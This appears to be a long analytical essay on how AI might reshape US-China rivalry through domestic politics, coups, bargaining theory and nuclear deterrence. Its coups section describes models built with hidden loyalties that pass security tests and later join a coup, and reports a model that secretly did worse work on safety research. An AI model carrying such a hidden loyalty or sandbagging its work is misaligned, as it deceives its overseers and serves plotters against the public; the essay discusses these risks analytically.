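*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI that can do almost any job. It argues that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can affect who holds power. A government that earned its revenue from AI would get little return from teaching people, keeping them healthy or helping them find work. Parents might still want human teachers, but the state would have no economic reason to pay for schools. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first, then lay off the ones they have, and eventually replace managers with AI too.

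Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that something similar could happen even if no ruler or company sought power. They distinguish the influence people have through voting from the influence they have because institutions cannot run without them. A benefits office might replace its clerks with AI to save money, a police force might buy robots to keep its officers safe, and a ministry might let a model draft regulations because it works faster. Each decision could be sensible, but enough of them would leave few clerks, officers or lawyers who could question an order. Elections could continue while governments found it easier to disregard what voters wanted.

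One remedy is to tax AI and share the proceeds. *Position* (2026) urges governments to tax AI use by the token (the small unit of text that language models process) before they lose their incentive to serve citizens. Sharing the proceeds could prevent poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it would also make citizens depend on the state for money, when the state used to depend on them for it.

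In the short run, automation may give governments a financial reason to keep people in work. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models a shift in income from wages to profits. Because governments tax labour more heavily than capital, the shift worsens the deficit, even though output and wages both rise in the model's baseline. The American government is especially exposed, since individual income and payroll taxes bring in more than four fifths of federal revenue. In China, personal income tax supplies only about 8 percent of tax revenue. The government there relies more on taxing companies and consumption, so it loses less revenue when wages fall as a share of income, though it still needs consumers with money to spend.

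So far AI has not removed the need for workers in either country, and the 2026 evidence on jobs is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in August that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but it saw no clear fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. At most, these results fit the start of the sequence Drago and Laine describe.

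*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. This is a strong assumption, because millions of people might be losing their jobs during those years while they could still vote, strike and block the construction of data centres. American voters would probably have several elections in which to respond. Chinese workers would have none, but the Communist Party could slow automation because it has long treated mass unemployment as a threat to its rule.

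### The comparison with oil states

Much of the case rests on an analogy with rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxes on their citizens' work. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), a review of the research, concluded that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. If oil has these effects by making rulers less dependent on taxpayers, income from AI might do the same.

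Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, disputed the finding that oil promotes authoritarianism. They followed individual countries between 1800 and 2006 and found no systematic tendency for them to become less democratic as their resource income grew. Many earlier studies had compared countries that had oil with countries that did not. Such comparisons can mislead because the countries also differ in other ways, as Saudi Arabia and Denmark do, and because a dictatorship that ruins its other industries will come to depend on oil even if oil did not cause the dictatorship.

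Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect began only in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. They found that after governments nationalised the industry, authoritarian countries with more oil were less likely to become democratic. This would be hard to see in data going back to 1800, because rulers received little of the money for most of that period. The reply convincingly explains why the two sides got different results, but it leaves the finding supported by only a few decades and a modest number of oil states.

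If Andersen and Ross are right, the political effect of AI will depend on who receives the profits. In the United States, they go mostly to private companies and their shareholders. The government has begun to take direct stakes in related industries, including about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, but it is still far from depending on such income. The Chinese leadership has more control over the country's companies and could redirect their profits more easily.

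Oil states also vary widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* is therefore wrong to list Oman among countries where most people live in abject poverty.

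Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers provide welfare when they need it to stay in power. Sultan Qaboos, for example, built schools and clinics in Oman after he took power in 1970 and faced an armed left-wing rebellion in the south. People whose work the state does not need can still get such services if they can threaten the ruler. AI could be worse than oil in this respect, because the technology that replaced their work could also help the police suppress that threat.

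Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each citizen. Research that Drago and Laine cite found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that fairly strong democracies did not. By analogy, income from AI would do more to entrench the Chinese regime than to undermine the American one. The analogy is limited because AI might also do the work of judges, tax inspectors and police officers, whereas oil could only make Norway's government less dependent on taxpayers.

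### Ruling with a smaller coalition

Selectorate theory gives a way to calculate what a ruler gains from needing fewer people. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 units to hand out and 1,000 possible supporters (the selectorate), and needs the support of 100 officers, officials and managers (the winning coalition). AI then takes over so much of their work that the ruler needs only 10 of them.

| Coalition | Selectorate | Payment per member | Chance of a place under a successor | What a deserter can expect |
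|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 10% | 10 |

Suppose the coalition shrinks from 100 members to 10 while the selectorate stays the same size. The payment per member rises from 10 units to 100, and the chance of a place in a successor's coalition falls from 10 percent to 1 percent. A deserter used to give up 10 units for an expected 1, and now gives up 100 for the same expected 1. Because the remaining insiders have far more to lose by deserting, they will put up with worse decisions.

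The ruler may not even have to pay them that much. In the simplest version of the theory, members stay loyal as long as they get slightly more than they could expect by deserting. That costs the ruler about 100 units with a coalition of 100 and about 10 with a coalition of 10, which leaves the other 990 for whatever the ruler wants, including a war.

In the last row of the table, AI also shrinks the selectorate. If only 100 people understand the systems well enough to help run the country, the 10 insiders have better prospects under a successor, so keeping them loyal again costs about 100 units. A few engineers might also be harder to dismiss than a hundred colonels, especially if one of the engineers could shut the systems down. AI therefore frees a ruler most when it reduces the number of people the ruler needs and makes those who remain easy to replace.

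In China, AI could remove what Jessica Weeks regarded as the main restraint on civilian autocrats, which is that senior officials can punish them. Officials can do this only while the leader needs them. If AI let a general secretary govern without their cooperation, China would become more firmly what Weeks calls a "boss" regime, the type that starts the most disputes in Kim's data. In the United States, AI does not change the number of votes a president legally needs to win. To free a president from needing those votes, AI would have to help cancel, rig or ignore an election, which today would require many people's cooperation.

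### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by the research organisation Forethought, examines how AI could remove the need for workers, soldiers and officials. A president or general could replace staff and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to one person instead of to the law. The head of an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into its models, so that military robots passed their security tests and then joined a coup after the army had deployed them. A small group could also have exclusive access to the most capable AI and use it for hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson distinguishes corporate coups from coups by a head of government, who already commands the armed forces.

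Soldiers and security officers have stopped coups by refusing to take part. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. They planned to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. The KGB's Alpha unit refused to attack, several army commanders stalled, and the coup collapsed on its third day. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the legislators out. The troops did not, and within three hours of the declaration 190 legislators had voted to end martial law.

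Refusing an order does not always prevent it from being carried out. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army into Beijing against protesters. His superiors removed and later imprisoned him, and his army went in without him. Soldiers killed hundreds of people, perhaps far more. In Washington in October 1973, the attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon, and the next official in line dismissed the prosecutor. Xu and the two American officials were easy to replace, but in Moscow and Seoul too many people hesitated at once for the plotters to find others in time.

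Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, each has a 10 percent chance of refusing, and a single refusal ruins it. If they decide independently, all 20 will take part only 12 percent of the time. If AI reduces the number of commanders needed to 3, all 3 will take part 73 percent of the time. Real commanders influence each other, so these figures are only illustrative.

Identical copies of an AI model act even less independently of one another than commanders do. A thousand drones that run the same model will probably all obey an order or all refuse it. If the model has a 10 percent chance of refusing, the coup goes ahead 90 percent of the time. A plotter can also test a copy in private beforehand and retrain the model if it refuses, whereas asking a colonel if he would obey would risk exposing the plot.

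This uniformity could also protect a constitution. If developers trained a model to refuse unlawful orders, and the training worked, every copy would refuse. Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules against helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and buying critical government systems from several independent suppliers. But plotters often claim to be acting lawfully. The Moscow group declared a state of emergency, and Yoon cited his constitutional power to impose martial law. A model would have to judge such claims within hours, perhaps using false information. In China, law-abiding AI would offer even less protection, because the armed forces answer to the party and Xi Jinping chairs the commission that commands them. Governments may also demand models with fewer restrictions, as the Pentagon did in its quarrel with Anthropic.

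Another safeguard is to give many different people access to powerful AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, recommends distributing data centres and the semiconductor supply chain across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. If legislators, courts, newspapers and rival companies had models as good as the president's, they would have a better chance of uncovering a plot or defending their networks. This would help most against a group that relied on exclusive access to AI, and less against a president with an obedient robot army, because the courts would still have no army of their own.

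Plotters also cannot yet count on AI to obey them. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had secretly done worse work on some safety research. A ruler who worried about this would keep human soldiers as a check on the machines, and those soldiers could still refuse orders. But this protection may not last, because developers are trying to make their models more reliable. A model that disobeys for reasons nobody understands could also fail a lawful government trying to stop a coup.

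### Unmanned weapons and democratic restraint

Replacing soldiers with machines could affect the rivalry even if nobody attempted a coup. Voters restrain their governments partly because they or their relatives might die in a war. Frank Sauer and Niklas Schörnig argued in *Killer Drones* (2012) that unmanned weapons are especially attractive to democracies because they keep soldiers out of danger, are expected to save money, and seem to allow precise attacks that respect the laws of war. They warned that these advantages could make democracies less reluctant to use force.

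American presidents have already cited the safety of their own forces as a legal argument for continuing attacks without approval from Congress. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves them or extends the deadline. In 2011, the Obama administration said that its bombing of Libya did not amount to hostilities, partly because American forces faced little risk of casualties. In autumn 2025, the Trump administration argued much the same about its attacks on boats it accused of smuggling drugs. Drones carried out most of the attacks, and the boats could not hit back. Both campaigns continued beyond 60 days without authorisation from Congress.

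China could hit back with missiles that can reach American bases in Japan and Guam, and unmanned weapons would not protect the people stationed there. Libya and the drug boats are therefore much better evidence of how a democracy may behave towards a weak opponent than of how it would behave towards a great power.

Unmanned weapons can also make small clashes less dangerous. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last minute. He said the strike might have killed 150 people, which would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran simulated crises and found that players escalated less after losing a drone than after losing an aircraft with a crew. But each side may also be more willing to shoot down the other's drones,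 or to send its own where it would not risk a pilot.

### When a lower cost of war makes war more likely

AI could lower the cost of war that a ruler feels, either because machines do the fighting or because the few insiders the ruler still depends on lose nothing by it. In the bargaining model, if two states are equally likely to win and war costs each of them 0.1, state A will accept no less than a 0.4 share of what is in dispute. If the cost A's ruler feels falls to 0.02, that minimum rises to 0.48. State B will still concede at most 0.6, so the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war shrinks from 0.20 to 0.12.

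This need not lead to war. If both rulers know the odds and the costs, they still prefer any split that gives A between 0.48 and 0.6 to fighting. An existing settlement that gives A 0.55 is as safe as before. If A's current share is below 0.48, B can offer it more. A then gets a better deal without a fight because its costs of war are lower, just as it would if its military were stronger.

War becomes more likely if B does not offer A a larger share. A has 0.45 and used to prefer peace, because war was worth only 0.4 to it. War is now worth 0.48, so A will fight unless B gives up at least another 0.03. B may refuse because it thinks A is bluffing when it claims that war would now hurt it less, or because it expects one concession to lead to further demands.

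A narrower bargaining range also makes it easier for overconfidence to prevent a deal. Suppose rulers A and B each believe they have a 58 percent chance of winning a war. If each counts the losses from fighting as equal to 10 percent of what is in dispute, each demands at least 48 percent of it, and a deal is possible because the two demands add up to 96 percent. If A's losses fall to 2 percent, A demands at least 56 percent. The demands then add up to 104 percent, so no deal satisfies both, even though the rulers are no more overconfident than before.

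Changes in military power would also upset settlements more easily if war brought smaller losses. Say A holds a share of 0.5 and its chance of winning a war rises from 50 to 55 percent. If its losses from fighting would equal 0.1, the smallest share it would accept without fighting is 0.45, so the settlement survives. If those losses would equal only 0.02, the smallest share it would accept is 0.53, and the two sides have to renegotiate.

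Nuclear weapons limit how far the felt cost of a war between the United States and China could fall. Suppose 0.08 of A's original cost of 0.1 comes from the danger that the war turns nuclear, and 0.02 from the soldiers it would lose. Taking every soldier off the battlefield would then lower the cost only to 0.08, and the range would still be 0.18 wide. For the cost to fall to 0.02, A's ruler would also have to believe that a war between machines would almost certainly not turn nuclear.

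## How AI changes the balance of power between states

AI could also change the rivalry without changing either regime. If AI let the United States out-produce and out-fight China within a few years, Beijing would have to give way or take a desperate risk, and it might matter little whether one leader or a committee made that choice. Many strategists think about AI this way, and their case is strongest if the shift in power is large and fast.

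### The case that power outweighs regimes

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest case that AI could change the balance of power between states. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They start from the realist premise that each state must guard its relative power. They argue that if AI agents can do the work of skilled people, a country's economic strength will depend less on its population and more on how many advanced chips it has to run them. They also argue that superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would speed up the invention of every other weapon.

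Hendrycks and his co-authors describe two military advantages a state might gain from AI. The lesser is "subnuclear dominance", which might come from a cyberweapon that could wreck a rival's critical infrastructure all at once but would leave its nuclear missiles intact. The greater is a "strategic monopoly", in which the rival could no longer rely on those missiles to retaliate. Sensors might reveal its submarines, AI might find all its mobile launchers, or a missile shield might stop its counterattack. They compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

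On these assumptions, differences between regimes seem to have little effect. In the bargaining model with even odds, the smallest share a ruler would accept rises from 0.4 to 0.48 if the ruler feels almost none of the cost of war. A superweapon that raised the chance of victory from 50 to 90 percent would raise that share from 0.4 to 0.8, a change five times as large.

The Aztec comparison doesn't fit the argument very well, though. Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. When he took the capital two years later, he had tens of thousands of indigenous allies, many from Tlaxcala, a long-standing enemy of the Aztecs. Smallpox had already killed much of the city's population. Spanish steel and horses mattered, but so did widespread opposition to Aztec rule.

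Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to try to prevent a rival's strategic monopoly by sabotaging any AI project that seems close to dominance. They could hack its training runs or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. Nuclear rivalry prompted similar proposals. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the American government considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Hendrycks and colleagues call the threat of mutual sabotage Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend agreed ladders of escalation, data centres far from cities, and more openness about what happens inside them. The logic would apply to any government that feared for its survival, whatever its political system.

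### Four ways AI affects a bargain

Better weapons do not always make a state more dangerous or more successful. The United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but lost both wars. In *The More Dismal Science*, Lindsay (2024) therefore asks how AI would affect each part of the bargaining model: each side's power to win, the costs of war, what the sides demand, and their uncertainty about all of these.

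Extra power need not cause a war if both sides can see it, because the weaker side can concede more. But many military uses of AI depend on surprise. Suppose state A secretly develops a cyberweapon that raises its chance of defeating state B from 50 to 75 percent, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 percent of the prize by fighting. A now wants at least 65 percent of the prize, while B, which still thinks the odds are even, will concede no more than 60 percent. A could reveal the weapon to justify its demand, but B would then repair the flaw that the weapon exploits.

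AI could make war more or less damaging to the states that fight it. Machines spare a state's own soldiers, which narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept, but they also make it easier to destroy the enemy's forces, which widens that range. Lindsay adds that a state fighting with robots reveals little about its willingness to suffer. Its opponent may kill civilians to test that willingness, and there is evidence that militants attacked by drones committed more terrorist attacks on civilians.

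AI also gives states more to fight over, including chips, data and skilled people. Taiwan matters more to Washington because the chipmaker TSMC is there. If TSMC doubled the island's value to both sides and the cost of a war stayed the same, each side's cost would fall from 0.1 to 0.05 as a share of that value, and the bargaining range, measured the same way, would be half as wide.

AI might increase uncertainty, because nobody knows how two automated forces would behave in battle against each other. It could also reduce uncertainty by helping analysts interpret intelligence.

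Lindsay concludes that the net effect is indeterminate. A state cannot have the most power, the lowest costs, the greatest influence and the least risk of war all at once, and the model treats its leaders' priorities among these as given. Those priorities depend partly on who governs, so domestic politics plays some part in the outcome even when only military technology changes.

### Why a fast shift in power can cause war

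War can also break out when neither side has any secrets, if power is shifting quickly enough. Fearon called this a commitment problem, and Robert Powell analysed it more generally in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the idea to AI and cites Powell's work as the canonical treatment.

Suppose a declining state and a rising rival dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A war in the first period would decide who holds the prize in both, and would reduce the declining state's payoff by 0.1. Today the declining state has a 0.7 chance of winning and the rival has a 0.3 chance. The declining state compares fighting now with the best peace it could hope for.

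| | Rival's chance rises to 0.7 | Rival's chance rises to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3 | 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3 |
| Peace: first period | 1 | 1 |
| Peace: second period | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Peace: total | 1.2 | 1.4 |

In the first period, the rival can offer at most the whole prize. In the second, it will concede only as much as the declining state could gain by fighting then. Fighting now is worth 1.3 to the declining state. If the rival's chance of winning rises to 0.7, the best peace is worth 1.2, so the declining state attacks. If the chance rises only to 0.5, peace is worth 1.4 and there is no war. The declining state attacks only if the rival's chance will rise above 0.6.

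Both sides would gain if the rival could commit to handing over 0.35 in the second period. Peace would then be worth 1.35 to the declining state, and the rival would do better than in a war it would probably lose. But the declining state knows that when the second period comes, the rival will have to hand over only 0.2.

The example assumes that both states know all the numbers and care as much about the second period as the first, and that nobody can enforce their agreements. It also assumes that the rival dictates terms once it is stronger. If the declining state could dictate them instead, and the rival would lose 0.1 by fighting a later war, the declining state would still get 0.4 in the second period, and peace would hold.

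The damage from war matters a lot too. Damage of 0.1 is low for a war that might turn nuclear. If it were 0.5, fighting now would be worth only 0.9, and the declining state would do better to hold the whole prize for one period and then lose it, which is worth 1.

Speed distinguishes AI from most earlier changes in power. Britain had several decades to adjust to the growth of the United States, and made concessions along the way. AI might give governments much less time, especially if a small lead compounds because developers use better models to build the next ones.

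### Who would attack over AGI

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios in which fear of AGI might lead to preventive war. They judged war unlikely overall, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one.

The two-period example suggests one reason why a state with an AGI monopoly may be more inclined to attack than a state about to fall behind, even though the second appears to have more to fear. Suppose a state is level with its rival today but expects its chance of winning a war to fall from 0.5 to 0.1 when the rival gets AGI. Fighting now is worth 0.9, while taking the whole prize for one period and nothing afterwards is worth 1, so the rival can offer it enough to avoid war. Now suppose a state already has AGI and expects its chance to fall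 from 0.9 to 0.5 when the rival catches up. Fighting now is worth 1.7 and the best peace is worth 1.4, so no offer can prevent war. Both states' chances fall by 0.4, but the monopolist is stronger today, so fighting before the shift is worth more to it.

In practice, a state that is pulling ahead may not be so generous. If it offered only half the prize in the first period, the state falling behind would get 0.5 from peace and would prefer to fight. The United States has tightened its chip controls while ahead of China, which is not an attempt to buy China off.

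Patell and Guest ask how Washington could persuade other governments that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A promise might not be enough, because any penalty for breaking it could seem trivial compared with the gains from world dominance. A government's intentions may also change. A Chinese planner who trusted the current American president would still have to worry that the next one might be less trustworthy, or that overwhelming power might change the current one.

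Some of the remedies they consider are domestic, such as changing the rules on who can take the country to war or writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern AI models. A moderately reassuring promise could be enough to prevent an attack, because Beijing may doubt that AI can deliver dominance at all.

If AI let an American president act without needing Congress, officials or soldiers, fewer people could hold the country to its promises. The same American lead in AI would then look more threatening to China's leaders.

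### Fearon's nuclear objection

Fearon himself doubts that AGI would shift power between nuclear states nearly as much as these arguments assume. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that a state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. A state that is losing on the battlefield can therefore still do terrible harm to the winner.

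North Korea shows how much nuclear weapons can protect a weak country. It has 7 percent of the population of the United States and 2 percent of China's, and a far smaller economy than either. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to survive an attack by a major power. Today its own weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous, and it has not disarmed despite America's much larger arsenal. Fearon therefore thinks that even enormous economic growth from AGI would give a country little ability to conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

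AGI could change this only by making possible either a first strike that destroyed all of the rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at the same time, and could not rehearse the attack under real conditions. Suppose the rival has 100 hidden weapons and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is 37 percent. At 99.9 percent per weapon it rises to 90 percent, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance that at least one weapon survives and could hit a city. The rival can also add decoys.

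Fearon thinks defence is even harder. A state facing a missile shield could use missiles that change course unpredictably, send a nuclear torpedo such as Russia's Poseidon, or smuggle a bomb into the other country in advance, much as Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia in 2025. A state can guard against hacking by disconnecting its nuclear command systems from outside networks. It can protect orders that must be sent by radio with strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes.

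Fearon accepts that AGI could matter a great deal in wars for smaller stakes or against countries without nuclear weapons. Drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh, and better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AGI would favour defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a similar view. Both sides in Ukraine have answered new drones with jammers and nets, and an army using AGI would still have to replace the machines it lost, so its factories would limit what it could do.

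The objection depends much more on geography, physics and the defender's ability to adapt than on any weakness in today's models, so recent progress in AI does not refute it. It is less reassuring about the transition, because decoys and new command systems take time to build. Fearon warns that trying to restore a threatened deterrent could itself be dangerous. In a severe crisis, each side might also fear that the other was about to strike first.

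### What nuclear deterrence leaves to domestic politics

If two nuclear powers can't safely conquer each other, their willingness to take risks matters more. Fearon compares a conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war.

Suppose two rulers dispute an island worth 5 units to ruler A and 10 to ruler B, and each would lose 100 units in a nuclear war. A will accept a risk of nuclear war of up to about 5 percent to get the island, and B up to about 9 percent, so A gives way first even if A has the better navy. If A expects to be overthrown after a retreat and counts that as a loss of 10, A will accept a risk of about 14 percent, even though neither side's armed forces have changed. B then has to give way or go further.

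Nuclear weapons limit what a state can gain from a lead in AI, but AI's effects on a ruler's fears, advisers and opponents can still change how much risk that ruler accepts. This supports the claim that AI will change the rival states more than the rivalry between them, at least in the sense that domestic change may explain more of the outcome.

Fearon also thinks the main dangers from AGI lie inside countries. He expects it to help small groups make biological or chemical weapons, and to help them and foreign governments run campaigns that spread distrust. AGI would probably leave people more divided and less willing to believe anyone, and a government that its citizens don't trust has trouble getting them to act together. He considers it fanciful that AGI could persuade most of a population of whatever its owner wanted. The United States and China share an interest in keeping new pathogens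 away from terrorists, but they have much less basis for an agreement on propaganda, which both might want to use.

Subversion of this kind supports the thesis only if it changes the political system, for example if a president used public distrust to ignore a court ruling or an election result. Greater distrust among Americans would not support it if Congress, the courts and elections still restrained the president as before.

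Fearon's argument also applies less well to Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons and no treaty that obliges the United States to fight for it. AI could therefore change the local military balance enough to affect a decision about Taiwan, even if neither great power could ever invade the other.

### Attacks based on false beliefs

A government that disagrees with Fearon might attack a rival's AI projects even if he is right. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND and another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for deterrence than what AGI can do. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders thought their position would only get worse.

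The two-period example shows how confident such leaders would have to be to attack. Suppose the declining state thinks its rival's chance of winning may jump from 0.3 to 0.7 but may also stay where it is. If it stays, peace is worth 1.6. Fighting now is worth 1.3, so the declining state attacks only if it puts the probability of the jump above 75 percent. If the true probability is 20 percent, peace is worth about 1.5 and attacking is a mistake.

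An autocrat surrounded by frightened advisers may be more likely to make that mistake, so domestic institutions could affect the outcome in this way too. But an open government could also make it. American AI companies have commercial reasons to advertise how powerful their technology will be, and Mueller doubts that Washington could do much to moderate their claims. Chinese leaders might believe those claims even if China's regime did not change. To that extent, Mueller's point favours the external route, because expecting a shift in power can alter the rivalry even if the shift never happens.

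China's leaders may not be close to panic. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, more influential figures in China than in America appear to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. China also has the spies and analysts to follow American progress closely. Mueller thinks China might prefer to let American companies go first and then copy them, in which case bombing their laboratories would be counterproductive.

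Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether faster progress would help. Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI, so a quick and transparent race could leave less room for misjudgement. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on rivals seeing each other's progress clearly, but rivals in a race have reasons to hide it.

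Mueller expects major wars to remain easier to deter than small or deniable attacks, such as sabotage or hacking a training run. A government could try one of these, hoping that nobody would trace it, and then face retaliation it had not planned for. A later paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new weapons, instead of staking its security on winning the race. A resilient industry would be a less tempting target whether or not the attacker's fears were justified.

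### If AI broke widely used encryption

A hypothetical break in encryption shows how a sudden advantage might work. Suppose two American AI companies, each testing an unreleased model, separately find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They tell the American government first, then announce that the weaknesses exist but keep their methods secret. Suppose also that the newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected.

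The United States would then learn of the weaknesses before China did, even if neither regime changed. If the methods worked against Chinese military or diplomatic messages, they could give Washington a large intelligence advantage. China could switch to the newer algorithms, but that would not protect messages that American agencies had already intercepted and stored.

An advantage like this would be hard to use as a threat, for the reason Lindsay gives. Telling Beijing that its codes are broken would prompt it to change them. Britain kept its success against German ciphers in the Second World War secret until the 1970s. Even with the deciphered messages, it took years to defeat the U-boats. Reading a rival's messages could also make war less likely, because a government that knows the rival's real position is less likely to mistake a firm warning for a bluff.

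The nuclear balance should survive even a serious failure of encryption. No mathematical discovery can break a printed code table that is random, secret, at least as long as the message and never used twice. Ordinary military communications depend much more on standard encryption than nuclear ones do, so the greater risk is to logistics, conventional operations and government secrets.

The head start might also be short. If two companies could make the discovery independently, other laboratories with comparable models probably could too, and CSIS estimates that American AI models are only months ahead of China's. The United States would have a reason to use the head start before it disappeared, much like the monopolist in the two-period example. China could respond by replacing its software, which is far safer than attacking a data centre.

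Domestic institutions would matter here too. In the example, private companies make the discovery, warn their own government, and then tell everyone, including China, that it exists, whereas a state laboratory might keep it secret. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report security flaws to the government within two days, which gives Beijing an early chance to exploit them.

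### Why the same technology makes some countries stronger

A country can invent a technology first and still gain less power from it than a rival. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued that for technologies used across the whole economy, such as electricity, widespread adoption matters more than the breakthrough itself. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economic power by spreading machine-based manufacturing across many industries. It had trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, which mattered more than having the best scientists. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but American businesses adopted computers more widely.

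For AI, this means that a country with slightly worse models could gain more from them if it uses them more widely. Suppose country A's models could raise output by 10 percent if every business used them well, but only 30 percent of the economy does. Country B's models could raise output by 8 percent, and half of its economy uses them well. A's output then rises by 3 percent and B's by 4 percent. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* likewise recommends that the United States prepare for a long period of adoption rather than a short race to AGI. Ding has found that China is much worse at spreading new technologies through its economy than at producing them, which could offset some of its progress in building models.

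AI could be adopted far faster than electricity was. People had to redesign factories to use electric motors, but AI agents may be able to rewrite a company's software and train its staff themselves. A weapon used by a few specialists, such as a method for breaking codes, needs hardly any adoption. Ding's argument is therefore stronger for economic power over decades than for military surprise over months.

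Matthew Daniels and Ben Chang argued in *National Power After AI* (2021), published by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, that AI could change which national characteristics are useful. They compared a major technology to a change in the natural environment, which can turn some old weaknesses into strengths and make some strengths useless. Railways, for example, increased the value of the raw materials for steel. They suggested that AI might favour authoritarian states that already collect vast amounts of data about their citizens. That example looks weaker now, since China's censorship damages the data its models learn from, but the general argument doesn't depend on it.

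Michael Mazarr, another RAND political scientist, tried to identify the characteristics that help countries succeed in long rivalries. *The Sources of Societal Competitiveness* (Mazarr, 2022) reports a 15-month study for the Pentagon that drew on historical comparisons, country case studies and hundreds of empirical papers. The study identified seven characteristics and assessed the United States on each.

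| Characteristic | What it involves | Among the greatest risks for the US in 2022? |
|---|---|---|
| National ambition and will | A drive to achieve and to influence the world | Yes |
| Unified national identity | Citizens who feel they belong to one nation | Yes |
| Shared opportunity | People can use their talents whatever their background | Yes |
| An active state | A government that supports progress without smothering it | No |
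| Effective institutions | Competent and legitimate public and private bodies | No |
| A learning and adapting society | Openness to new ideas and willingness to change | Yes |
| Competitive diversity and pluralism | Varied people and several centres of authority | No |

The study also found that the characteristics work best together, that any of them can become harmful in excess, and that countries decline when their elites serve themselves. It relies on broad historical patterns, which are hard to quantify and easy to fit to countries already known to have succeeded. It did not rank the United States against China.

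In RAND's *A New Age of Nations* (2026), Mazarr applied this framework to AI and argued that success will be more a social challenge than a technological one. In a RAND podcast (2026), he pointed out that French scientists had advanced industrial technology as much as the British had, but Britain gained more from it because it had entrepreneurs, private capital and networks of engineers. Britain then spent 50 to 75 years reforming child labour, workers' rights and politics.

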